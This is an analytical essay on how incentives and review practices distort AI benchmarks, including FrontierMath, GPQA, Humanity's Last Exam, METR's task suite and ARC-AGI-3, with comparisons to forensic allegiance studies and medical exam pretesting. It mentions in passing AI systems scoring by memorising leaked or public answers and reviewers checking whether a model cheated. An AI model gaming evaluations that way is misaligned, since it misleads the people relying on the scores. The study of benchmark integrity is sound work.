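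The revision removed seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back must remain. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in the whole tier, so it missed at most one of those. Access to the solutions therefore can't explain most of its score. The questions were less secret by then, because testing a model on its developer's website or servers sends the questions to the developer. Epoch AI avoided this for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by running it on another firm's servers, but it can't do so when a company doesn't let other firms run its model.

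### What Epoch AI changed

After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. In June 2025 it also promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access and name the funders at release. Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores. The promise on ownership came too late to cover Tier 4, which OpenAI had already commissioned. OpenAI could see more than half of the Tier 4 problems.

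Epoch AI now publishes a list of its larger funders and clients. It has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI while testing their models, much as some auditors sell other services to the companies they audit. It also discloses that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model, Epoch AI disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2%, though one unflattering result doesn't prove independence.

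The newer FrontierMath: Open Problems has no answer key because it uses problems that nobody has solved. A computer program checks each proposed solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* offers companies access to these programs for a fee and commits to granting it uniformly, with no exclusive deals. An editorial board decides whether each problem is interesting enough, so the proposer doesn't have the final word on its rating. OpenAI also helped fund this project, but there were no solutions for it to receive early.

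*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, applies the same idea to 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom selected them from a public list of 652, and a model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% with a budget of $300 per problem, and the other four systems solved none. Nobody can inflate these scores with a leaked solution, and an error in an answer key can't cause a correct proof to be marked wrong. Someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean, and a mistake could make a problem easier or harder than the original.

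## Paying question writers to be hard: GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA (2023) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2025) are sets of difficult academic questions that outside experts wrote for money or prizes. GPQA paid writers more if other experts could answer their questions and skilled non-experts couldn't. HLE accepted only questions that leading AI models got wrong, a condition that FrontierMath's Tier 4 reward also had, and gave prizes for the best questions. Estimates of the share of faulty questions are around 8% for GPQA's most widely used set and 15% to 29% for HLE or parts of it.

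### Two definitions of a hard question

David Rein, now at METR, and colleagues described the first payment scheme in *GPQA* (2023). The multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry. Writers earned a base fee, a bonus when other experts chose the recorded answer (the *answer key*), and another when skilled non-experts did not.

Two experts in the writer's field tried each question, and the writer could revise it after the first expert's comments. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it, with free use of the web. They spent over 35 minutes per question on average, partly because they earned large bonuses for correct answers. AI developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake.

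The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, organised HLE. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool, from which the organisers awarded $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which later appeared in Nature.

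HLE tested each question on AI models before the writer could submit it, a method called *adversarial filtering*. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that a question with a short written answer could be submitted only if every model got it wrong. That meant four models if the question included an image and six if it was only text. One model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed.

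Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve them, and the organisers and expert reviewers then narrowed about 6,000 candidates to a public set of 2,500 and a smaller private one. But according to Phan and colleagues, the reviewers did not have to confirm that an answer was right if fully checking the writer's solution would take more than five minutes.

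GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) spent similar amounts per question. GPQA paid almost $100 an hour for very roughly two hours of work on each question, of which only about half an hour was writing. HLE's prizes average $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, but they all went to writers.

### What a wrong answer key earns

Under GPQA's rule, a writer can expect to earn

b + 2·x·p + 3·y·(1 − q)

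Here b is the base fee, x is the bonus for each expert who matches the key, and y is the bonus for each non-expert who doesn't. An expert matches the key with probability p, and a non-expert with probability q. The table uses illustrative sums of $10 for b, $20 for x and $15 for y, and invented values for p and q.

| Question | Expert matches key | Non-expert matches key | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
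| Sound and hard | 80% | 34% | $72 |
| Two defensible answers | 50% | 25% | $64 |
| Wrong key | 10% | 20% | $50 |

The writer earns $22 more for the sound question than for the wrongly keyed one, entirely because of the expert bonus. The non-expert bonus pays slightly more for the wrongly keyed question, since non-experts who work out the true answer also fail to match the key. At these probabilities, any expert bonus above $4.50 would make the sound question pay better. The rule protects much less against ambiguity, which costs the writer only $8.

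Experts can also choose the answer marked correct when it contains an error. In one GPQA question on quantum computing, the marked answer had a wrong coefficient, but a solver could still identify it as the intended answer by ruling out the other options. The writer of such a question would collect the expert bonus.

If every HLE prize went to one of the 2,500 public questions, an accepted question had a 2% chance of winning $5,000 and a 20% chance of winning $500, worth $200 on average. If the models fail a sound, hard question half the time, and reviewers accept 40% of the sound questions that the models fail, the writer can expect 0.5 × 0.4 × $200, or $40. The models might fail a question with a wrong answer key 98% of the time. If hurried reviewers accept 30% of those, the writer can expect about $59. Writing the flawed question would pay less than writing the sound one only if reviewers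 accepted fewer than about 20% of the flawed questions that reached them.

These figures probably overstate what a writer could expect to gain from a faulty question, because the organisers chose the prizewinners themselves and may have checked them more closely. But a question could earn its writer authorship without winning a prize.

Few academics would knowingly submit a wrong answer under their own name, so the pay rule matters more for a writer who hasn't noticed their mistake. Suppose several models agree on a different answer, and an hour of checking would show that they are right. A GPQA writer who corrects the answer key raises their expected pay from $50 to $72, but an HLE writer who corrects it can no longer submit the question, because HLE only accepts questions that the models get wrong.

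### How a few errors become many

Adversarial filtering favours questions with wrong answer keys, as FrontierMath's Tier 4 reward did. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another decides how much of it to accept. The question was what share of the draft the second model should be expected to accept if both models are the same. The correct answer is all of it, but the writer's key gave a smaller share because small differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic can make the two copies disagree slightly. A model that correctly applied the theory would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter.

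By HLE's own counts, 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the filter. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and the models failed all of them, those 3,500 faulty questions would make up 27% of the questions that passed. Only 14% of the sound attempts would have passed. If the models fail every faulty question, the filter multiplies the faulty share by 70,000/13,000, or about 5.4, so even 3% at the start becomes 16%. These estimates are rough, since many attempts were probably revisions of the same question.

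Repeated revision can also let faulty questions through. Suppose a writer keeps changing a question that the models can solve until they appear to fail. Each change has a 10% chance of making the question too hard for them and a 3% chance of introducing an error that makes them appear to fail. However many tries it takes, about 23% of the questions that pass (3 in 13) will be faulty. The organisers encouraged some revision of this kind by letting writers adjust a question, for instance by adding answer choices, if a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

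The filter doesn't always favor ambiguous questions. If a question has two defensible answers and six models choose between them independently, the chance that all six miss the one marked correct is 1 in 64. If the models all interpret the question the same way, as similar systems often do, the chance is 1 in 2.

The reviewers could still have removed many of the errors. The share of faulty questions would fall from 27% to 15.4%, the organisers' later estimate, if a faulty question were half as likely as a sound one to pass review. The reviewers could have achieved that without solving every question, since a specialist can spot some errors within five minutes.

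### The FutureHouse audit and the organisers' reply

The organisers knew that the review had missed errors. After releasing HLE, they ran a bug bounty that offered outsiders financial rewards for finding mistakes the original rule had allowed. The bounty ran until 21 March 2025, and the organisers finalised the public set at 2,500 questions on 3 April, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*.

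Later that year FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, reported that many errors remained. It had noticed problems while testing its agents on HLE's chemistry and biology questions, and then used human reviewers and AI to check the answers against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

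FutureHouse also had a stake, because a test whose answers agree with the literature will favour tools that search the literature. Judging answers by that agreement was debatable for HLE, which accepted questions based on unpublished research. An answer from someone's own experiments can be right even if it conflicts with published papers.

The organisers responded by having several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when they counted a question as faulty if even one reviewer dissented. They argue that a single reviewer often misses something important, such as a decades-old paper that supports the answer. They also say that some outside reviewers misunderstood the multiple-choice questions, which may ask for the most plausible option rather than an answer that would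 stand by itself.

For HLE as a whole, the organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%. Before release, they paid for two rounds of audits in which students from leading US universities fully solved a sample of questions. After the first round, the organisers removed or revised questions with problems like those the students had found. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions* gives a sample of 200 for each round, while the earlier preprint gives 300. With 200 questions, the 95% interval for the disagreement rate is about 10% to 20%.

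Both the organisers and the question writers had an interest in a low figure. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The author often knew the subject best but could lose credit for the question if the objection stood. These discussions could correct a mistaken objection, but they could also help a stubborn author wear down a student. A panel of experts with no connection to HLE could hear the author's case and then decide without the author.

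Still, the organisers' reply explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%, because seven of the eleven percentage points come from relying on one dissenting reviewer rather than the considered judgment of several. Even by the organisers' own figure, nearly one in five of these questions may be faulty.

### A corrected version

Zhai and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 public HLE questions. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% that they revised or left as uncertain don't all have wrong answers. Many revisions fixed only the writer's explanation or the formatting, and the reviewers often lacked the specialist knowledge to settle the uncertain cases.

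Their test results give a better idea of how many errors affect scores. They ran AI models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, and reported separate results for questions whose wording or answer they had changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the revised questions, so the revised questions must make up about 26% of the total. Most other models' results give nearly the same share. The last column of the table shows each model's score on the unchanged questions, calculated from this share.

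| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% | 24% |

The corrected questions were easier than the unchanged ones for every model in the table, and much easier for the weaker models. Adversarial filtering would produce this pattern, because a sound question had to be hard to be accepted into HLE, while a fairly easy one could be accepted if its answer key was wrong.

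The pattern could have other causes. The unchanged questions include the uncertain ones, and any wrong answer keys among them lower the scores in the last column. Alibaba's reviewers also used AI answers as one of their checks, which may have biased the corrected keys towards answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but some circularity is hard to rule out.

Alibaba tested its own Qwen models on the questions it had corrected, but it doesn't seem to have favoured them. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points overall, near the bottom of the range of 7.8 to 11.5 for the models in the table.

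The corrections raised scores and separated two models that had tied, but otherwise left the order of the models unchanged. That may not hold for other benchmarks, because a few bad questions can decide the ranking when most models get nearly everything right. Stanford AI Lab describes corrections to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

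### Scores and ceilings

GPQA no longer separates the best models. As of 1 September 2026, the testing company Vals AI ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on *GPQA Diamond* with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, and Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated". The experts who checked the Diamond questions averaged 81.3%, according to LabIndex, a website that tracks benchmarks.

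HLE scores have also risen quickly. GPT-4o scored 2.7% in the organisers' original test, a figure that was low partly by design because they had used it and other models to filter the questions. GPT-5 scored 25.3%. By February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40% on Alibaba's text-only version before corrections, and developers have released much stronger models since.

As with FrontierMath, faulty keys limit how high an honest score can go. If a share f of the questions have faulty keys, and a model that answers every sound question correctly matches a faulty key with probability m, its score will be

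(1 − f) + f·m

If f is the organisers' 15.4% and m is zero, HLE's ceiling is about 85%. With Alibaba's 26% for f, it is 74%. The second figure is probably too low, because the best models' answers matched the original key on about 20% of the revised questions, and some of those keys needed only a change in formatting. Setting m to 20% raises the ceiling from 74% to 79%. Any errors among the uncertain questions would lower it.

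A score well above the ceiling would suggest that a model had memorised HLE's public answers. The organisers keep some questions private partly to detect this. They also plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach the "noise ceiling".

GPQA Diamond may already be in that position. LabIndex reports an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the benchmark's 198 questions, or about 16, may be invalid. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed only nine questions in total, so if 16 are invalid, it matched the answer key on at least seven of them. Guessing among four options would match about four on average, and seven or more about 8% of the time. The estimate may therefore be a little high, the model may have learned to predict the kinds of mistakes question writers make, or the answers may have been in its training data.

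A later audit covered GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro. 0dev's summary, *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, reports that up to 12% of questions were faulty and that the best models scored around 98% on the cleaned versions. Some of the faults were in formatting, which may not stop a model from choosing the answer marked correct.

### How much the pay rule explains

Differences in subject explain little of the gap between the two benchmarks. GPQA covers only biology, physics and chemistry, and HLE's organisers found 18% disagreement in a similar group of subjects, more than twice the estimate for GPQA Diamond. HLE's errors also extend beyond fields where experts often disagree. Among the questions that Alibaba didn't accept unchanged, its reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics answers wrong, compared with 38% in biology and medicine. However, HLE's questions are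 more obscure than GPQA's, which makes mistakes easier to make and harder to find.

Checks by other experts matter more, as GPQA's figures show. Before selecting any questions, Rein and colleagues found that experts agreed with the answer key 65% of the time, or 74% counting cases where the expert later recognised their mistake. Up to 26% of the original questions may therefore have been faulty, even though every writer stood to earn more for a sound one. The true share is probably lower, because some experts would have been wrong without realising it, but it could easily have been as high as HLE's. GPQA Diamond has fewer errors largely because Rein and colleagues discarded questions on which the experts disagreed.

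GPQA's pay rule probably helped by encouraging writers to check their work, but nobody has measured by how much. The rule also depended on the expert checks, because the expert bonus was based on them. To isolate the rule's effect, an organiser could randomly assign writers to a flat fee or to GPQA's bonuses, and have the same experts check both sets of questions without knowing which was which. If 25% of the flat-fee questions were faulty and the bonuses cut that to 15%, about 250 questions in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

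HLE's prizes were probably less harmful than its filter. The organisers could have kept both and still removed most of the wrong answers from the key by asking experts to solve each question without seeing the writer's answer. Two one-hour attempts at each of the 2,500 public questions, at $100 an hour, would have cost $500,000, as much as the whole prize pool. The organisers could have covered half of that by halving every prize, and paid each reduced prize only if the experts reached the writer's answer.

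## Contributors who care how the result comes out

Task writers can have a stake in a cause as well as in their pay. abstractapplic, who built a task for METR's bounty, once described METR's task writers and playtesters as "people with a financial and ideological stake in reporting larger numbers". The ideological stake would presumably be a wish to warn people about AI.

The remark was about a method that METR didn't use. abstractapplic had believed METR would rely entirely on times from writers and playtesters, and considered its actual protocol, with paid baseliners, "less dubious". abstractapplic stopped building tasks mainly because of this misunderstanding, and took at least half the blame for it. METR therefore lost a contributor who is sceptical of predictions of AI doom. If other sceptics leave more readily than worried people do, its remaining writers will lean towards the worried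 side.

abstractapplic still thinks that METR's biases push its conclusions "in the scarier direction". Asked for examples in the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic mentioned that some solutions may have leaked, that newer models have had more chances to train on the tasks, and that tidy programming problems suit AI. Another example was that estimated times are probably too long and baselines too short, which would make progress look too steep. None of these requires an ideological motive. A leaked solution helps an AI system whatever the task's writer believes.

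### How beliefs can sway honest work

A contributor's beliefs can affect an evaluation wherever reasonable people might decide differently, starting with the choice of tasks. In its call for submissions, METR asked for tasks that suit the strengths of AI agents, such as jobs that need only code and a command line. It also told writers not to add artificial obstacles. These instructions make sense for finding out whether a model could be dangerous, but the resulting tasks will tend to overstate how much ordinary work AI can do. A writer who already expects AI to do well may not notice that other kinds of work are missing.

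Someone also has to choose which success rate to report. METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate are four to six times shorter. A person who wanted to alarm readers would prefer the 50% figure. The choice barely affects the trend, though, since horizons double every 207 days at 50% and every 204 days at 80%.

Researchers can also bias estimated times in smaller ways. Suppose a researcher thinks a task would take between 6 and 12 hours. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 8.5 hours, but the researcher could honestly write down 10, which is about 18% longer. If every task length were 18% too long, METR's trend, which has a doubling time of 131 days, would reach each milestone about a month early.

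People may also look harder for mistakes in results that surprise them. Suppose 20 tasks in a suite of 200 have faulty scoring programs. Ten reject correct work and ten accept bad work. A reviewer who expects AI to succeed investigates its failures more closely than its successes, and fixes eight of the programs that reject correct work but only four of those that accept bad work. Even though every fix is right, six false passes and two false failures remain, so a system affected by all eight errors scores two percentage points too high.

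### Which way a worried contributor might lean

METR told potential contributors that it wanted a set of tasks where a system that succeeded at most of them would be quite likely to pose a catastrophic risk, and one that made little progress would be very unlikely to. A task writer who shares this aim has good reason to worry that a dangerous model will score low and be judged safe. They might therefore remove anything that could make a capable model fail for irrelevant reasons, which would raise scores.

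Another writer with the same fears might worry more about false alarms, since people could ignore a real warning after several mistaken ones. That writer would check an AI system's successes more carefully, which would lower scores.

Third, worried people may keep their best tasks to themselves. METR asked contributors to keep tasks and solutions off the public web and to turn off ChatGPT's history while working on them, so that developers wouldn't train on the material. Someone who doubts that a test will stay private may not contribute at all, and the FrontierMath contractor's protest suggests that some people care a good deal about who can see their work. If people withhold the tasks that are hardest for AI, the remaining tasks will make AI look stronger, though nobody intended this.

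METR's recruitment probably attracted people with similar concerns. It advertised the bounty on LessWrong, where many members worry about AI risk, and offered a 10% chance of $200 to anyone who referred a successful contributor. It also offered acknowledgement in its paper and possible co-authorship. These are cheap ways to find capable people, but they spread the invitation through one social network. Contributors may therefore make the same mistakes in judging which tasks matter and what a competent person finds difficult.

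Several of METR's own choices make AI look weaker or its progress slower. It leaves out failed human attempts, which shortens the recorded lengths of long tasks. On RE-Bench, AI systems have to match the average score of people who could use AI tools themselves, so the standard may be too high. METR also led with the 207-day doubling time for 2019 to 2025, although OpenAI's o3 was significantly above that trend and progress since 2024 looked faster. AI would be able to do month-long tasks in mid-2029 if the long-run trend held, but would have an even chance of doing so by the end of 2027 if the recent one did.

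An organisation set on alarming people would probably have led with the faster trend, and METR did not. This is decent evidence against a deliberate slant in its main analysis, but weaker evidence about the many small judgments behind the task lengths, which outsiders can't easily check.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test built by sceptics

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, has long doubted that AI systems reason as people do. In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), it argues that AI reasoning depends on what a model learned about a subject in training, while human reasoning does not, and that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations are "still well outside our reach". The foundation builds tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and asks the public for donations to continue this work. Its stake is therefore roughly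 the opposite of the one abstractapplic saw at METR.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation announced in March 2026 that people could solve 100% of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

The foundation tested its games on members of the public in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, nobody mentioned the foundation or AI to them, so they had no reason to favor either side. They had 90 minutes and earned $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. The paper reports 486 participants, and the foundation's later data release reports 458.

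A few participants gave up quickly on hard games and moved on to easier ones. With limited time and $5 for each solution, this was a sensible way to earn more, as it was for some of METR's baseliners. The foundation excluded these participants' sessions because it thought they had misunderstood the incentives. Excluding them probably made human performance look better.

About ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted it only if at least two of them finished every level. It revised or dropped the rest, starting from 414 candidates. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games follows from this rule. A game that only one person in ten can solve would still pass with a chance of

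1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%

The foundation made the 25 public games easier than the private ones, and 145 of 342 attempts at them (42%) succeeded. A typical member of the public would therefore fail more often than not.

### How ARC-AGI-3 sets the human standard

AI systems earn points for using few actions as well as for finishing. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

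(h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI system took, and h is the human baseline. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation limits the credit for beating the human baseline. Later levels count for more, so the last of five levels makes up a third of a game's score.

The Decoder reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. The foundation later changed it to the median of the people who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if an even number completed it. Because this excludes people who got stuck, the median player on a level that only three of ten people finish is still the second-best of the ten.

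momom2, a LessWrong user, called the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measures to get the result it wanted. momom2 objected that the rules guarantee a high human score and punish any AI system that falls short of it. A person who completed every level with one and a half times the baseline number of actions would score only 44%.

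The foundation says it squares the ratio to penalise systems that try moves blindly, and that it adapted the formula from one used in robot navigation. Chollet has also said that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed, so the baseline did not come from an elite group. The change to the median reduced the effect of lucky runs and raised both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point.

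momom2 is right that the two headline numbers measure different things. One is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the other is an efficiency score. To compare like with like, the foundation could have reported the average score of all its testers, including those who failed.

But the scoring rule didn't create the gap. The foundation stops an AI system that takes more than five times as many actions on a level as a typical human. Under the revised baseline, a system that finishes a level within that limit earns at least about 4% for it. Even allowing for the stricter baseline at launch, a score of 0.5% means the system finished only a small part of the games. The limit may have hurt AI systems, however, because one that was slow to learn the rules on an early level never got to play later levels efficiently.

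The foundation's payment scheme also favoured AI. Testers earned $5 for solving a game however many actions they took, so they had little reason to use fewer. A bonus for using few actions would probably have set a tougher standard.

### From under 1% to 100%

The harness, the software through which a model plays, mattered more than the details of the human baseline. The foundation's official rules excluded harnesses designed for the benchmark, on the grounds that scores obtained with them measure the designers' ingenuity. The foundation had some evidence for this, since a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

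OpenAI objected in July that the official setup was holding its models back. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it described two settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. OpenAI had an interest in higher scores, but the settings were general rather than designed for particular games, so the foundation's argument against specialised harnesses hardly applied to them.

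The foundation tested the next model both ways. The table shows the best scores the foundation verified on its semi-private games. The March and July figures come from the paper and from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | With OpenAI's settings |
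|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) pointed out that it did so only with a special setup.

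Anyone who prefers a particular result could choose a comparison that favors it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, describes how people widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different setups. On the standard setup, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

Zeng and colleagues show how a decision about when to stop can raise a score. They built a harness that reached about 99% on the public games. If a game scored below 80, they ran it again with another model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. They disclosed this rule, but it could only raise the total.

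The foundation's scepticism may have influenced which puzzles it chose and how it scored them, but it still published results that went against its expectations. It released both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the day the model launched, and reported that the model had used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Within eight months of the launch, an AI system had the highest possible score. Designers' opinions have little further influence on the score once the games and the formula are fixed and a computer counts the actions.

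### Experts who were told which side had hired them

Psychologists have measured this kind of leaning in other fields, where they call it an *allegiance effect*, a shift in a judge's scores towards the side or theory the judge favours or works for. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested for it in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from the same four case files. They randomly led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

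The experts scored each offender with two standard instruments. The PCL-R, a checklist for psychopathy, requires judgments about traits such as lack of remorse. The Static-99R, which predicts whether sex offenders will reoffend, relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores on both, and the differences were larger on the PCL-R.

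The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen expert from the prosecution group would give a higher score than one from the defence group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The experts were assigned to sides at random, so the difference can't be due to each side picking experts who already agreed with it. It is an average, though, and doesn't show that every expert favoured their own side.

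Psychotherapy researchers often test treatments they helped develop, and their allegiance is also associated with the results. In *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, also from 2013, Munder, Brütsch and colleagues combined 30 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. They found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' preference for a treatment and how well it did.

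This is weaker evidence of bias than the forensic experiment, since researchers may prefer a treatment because it works, and may also deliver their favourite treatment with more skill. Munder and colleagues also found that the correlation depended on whether the meta-analysts themselves believed in allegiance bias, so people who study this problem can evidently have a stake in the answer.

No study appears to have measured an allegiance effect among people who write or rate AI tasks. The forensic experiment is a reason to look first at the ratings that depend most on judgment, such as estimated times and decisions about whether an AI system cheated. The person recording a timed baseline has much less opportunity to bias it.

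The effect could be large enough to matter. METR's time estimates have a standard deviation of 1.05 in the natural logarithm of time. If two groups of estimators differed by 0.85 standard deviations, one group's estimates would be 2.4 times as long as the other's. This is close to a worst case, since it uses the largest effect in the experiment and assumes that it carries over to a very different job. The forensic experts also had a client to please, while a task writer may only have an opinion about how the result should come out.

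### What blinding can and cannot do

METR guarded against this problem when it made its shortest tasks, which take people seconds. It blinded the task writers, as OpenAI blinded GDPval's graders. According to Kwa and colleagues, the writers produced 71 tasks without running any AI models on them. METR then removed the tasks that more than one baseliner had failed, which left 66. It also used a separate set of tasks to develop the prompts for the models.

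A writer who doesn't know which tasks a model passes can't selectively keep the ones that give a result they like. The rule for removing tasks was also sound, because it depended on human failures rather than AI results.

METR's task writers knew roughly what AI could do. METR created these tasks to measure old models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose weaknesses were well known by then, and needed some that those models could pass. One of METR's authors also said in a comment on abstractapplic's post that Claude had written many of the tasks. An AI model may tend to write questions that AI models can answer easily, even if nobody has tested the questions.

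Blinding task writers to the results also won't make the tasks more varied if every writer comes from the same network and thinks of the same kinds of work. Blinding doesn't last, either. When METR revised its suite in 2026, it already had results for many models on the existing tasks, so its staff could have known which way changing a task's time would move the trend.

METR could use blinding more widely with little extra effort. A researcher could record a time estimate for a task before anyone runs an AI system on it, and would then have to give a written reason for changing the estimate. Reviewers could judge possible cheating without knowing which model produced the work, although they might sometimes recognise the model's style.

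An experiment like the forensic one would show whether such precautions are necessary. An organiser could ask 64 engineers to estimate times for the same 20 tasks, telling half that the client is a group warning about AI and half that the client is a company that thinks AI is overrated. With 32 engineers in each group, a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups' average estimates would be two standard errors from zero. If each estimate took ten minutes and the engineers earned $100 an hour, they would cost about $21,000. The organiser would have to mislead the engineers about the client, as Murrie and colleagues misled their experts, and explain the deception afterwards.

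## Licensing examinations, where the item writer's difficulty guess is checked

Medical licensing boards measure how hard a question is rather than relying on its writer's opinion. They first give the question to real candidates, without counting it towards their results, and see how many get it right. They still use expert judgment to set the pass mark, though researchers have repeatedly found that the experts are poor at predicting how candidates will do.

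### From a draft to a scored question

Doctors with an MD must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) before they can practise unsupervised in the US. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) runs it with the Federation of State Medical Boards. *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009) describes how a multiple-choice question gets from first draft to live exam.

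New writers, mostly doctors and medical school teachers, attend a workshop of several days and then write roughly 50 questions a year in their own field. They receive a small honorarium and some continuing education credit. NBME's *Test Committees* now lists travel expenses and letters supporting promotion among the benefits. None of these rewards increases with the difficulty of a question.

An editor removes flaws that would make a question harder for irrelevant reasons or reveal the answer to people who are good at taking tests. The writer then reads the question aloud to a committee, which accepts, rewrites or deletes it. Committees accept at least 90% of the questions they review, so most go on to *pretesting*, the unscored trial.

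At least 200 candidates answer each new question during a real exam. They can't tell which questions count, so they have reason to try hard on all of them, and no candidate gains by making a question look difficult. METR's baseliners, by contrast, knew that METR was timing them and earned more the longer they worked.

NBME then calculates the share of candidates who answered each question correctly, which generally has to be between 30% and 97%. It also calculates the question's *discrimination*, which measures whether candidates who did well on the whole exam were more likely to get it right than those who did badly. Questions that pass go to a second committee, which reviews each one before it counts towards anyone's score and again three years later.

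Because of the lower limit, writers, unlike those for Humanity's Last Exam, have no reason to make questions as hard as possible. The discrimination check also catches many wrong answer keys. If 45% of the weaker candidates choose the answer marked correct but only 30% of the stronger ones do, that answer is probably wrong and many of the stronger candidates have found the right one.

NBME (2026) still lists an unscored trial among the steps for its exams, though its methods have changed. NBME's *2025/2026 Annual Transparency Report* (2026) describes research in which AI produces starter drafts for committee members to rework. A doctor who co-chairs one committee found that the drafts sped up the work, but that it was easier to start from scratch on questions that require several layers of decisions. A trial on candidates measures a question's difficulty in the same way whether a person or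 AI wrote the first draft.

### Learning difficulty from the answers

A trial with 200 candidates measures a question's difficulty fairly precisely. If 60% answer correctly, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. But the result also depends on who took the exam, since a strong group will make any question look easier.

*Item response theory* corrects for this by estimating the candidates' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

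P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

P is the chance of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the candidate's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one point above the difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one point below. More complex versions also allow for guessing and for differences in how sharply questions separate stronger candidates from weaker ones.

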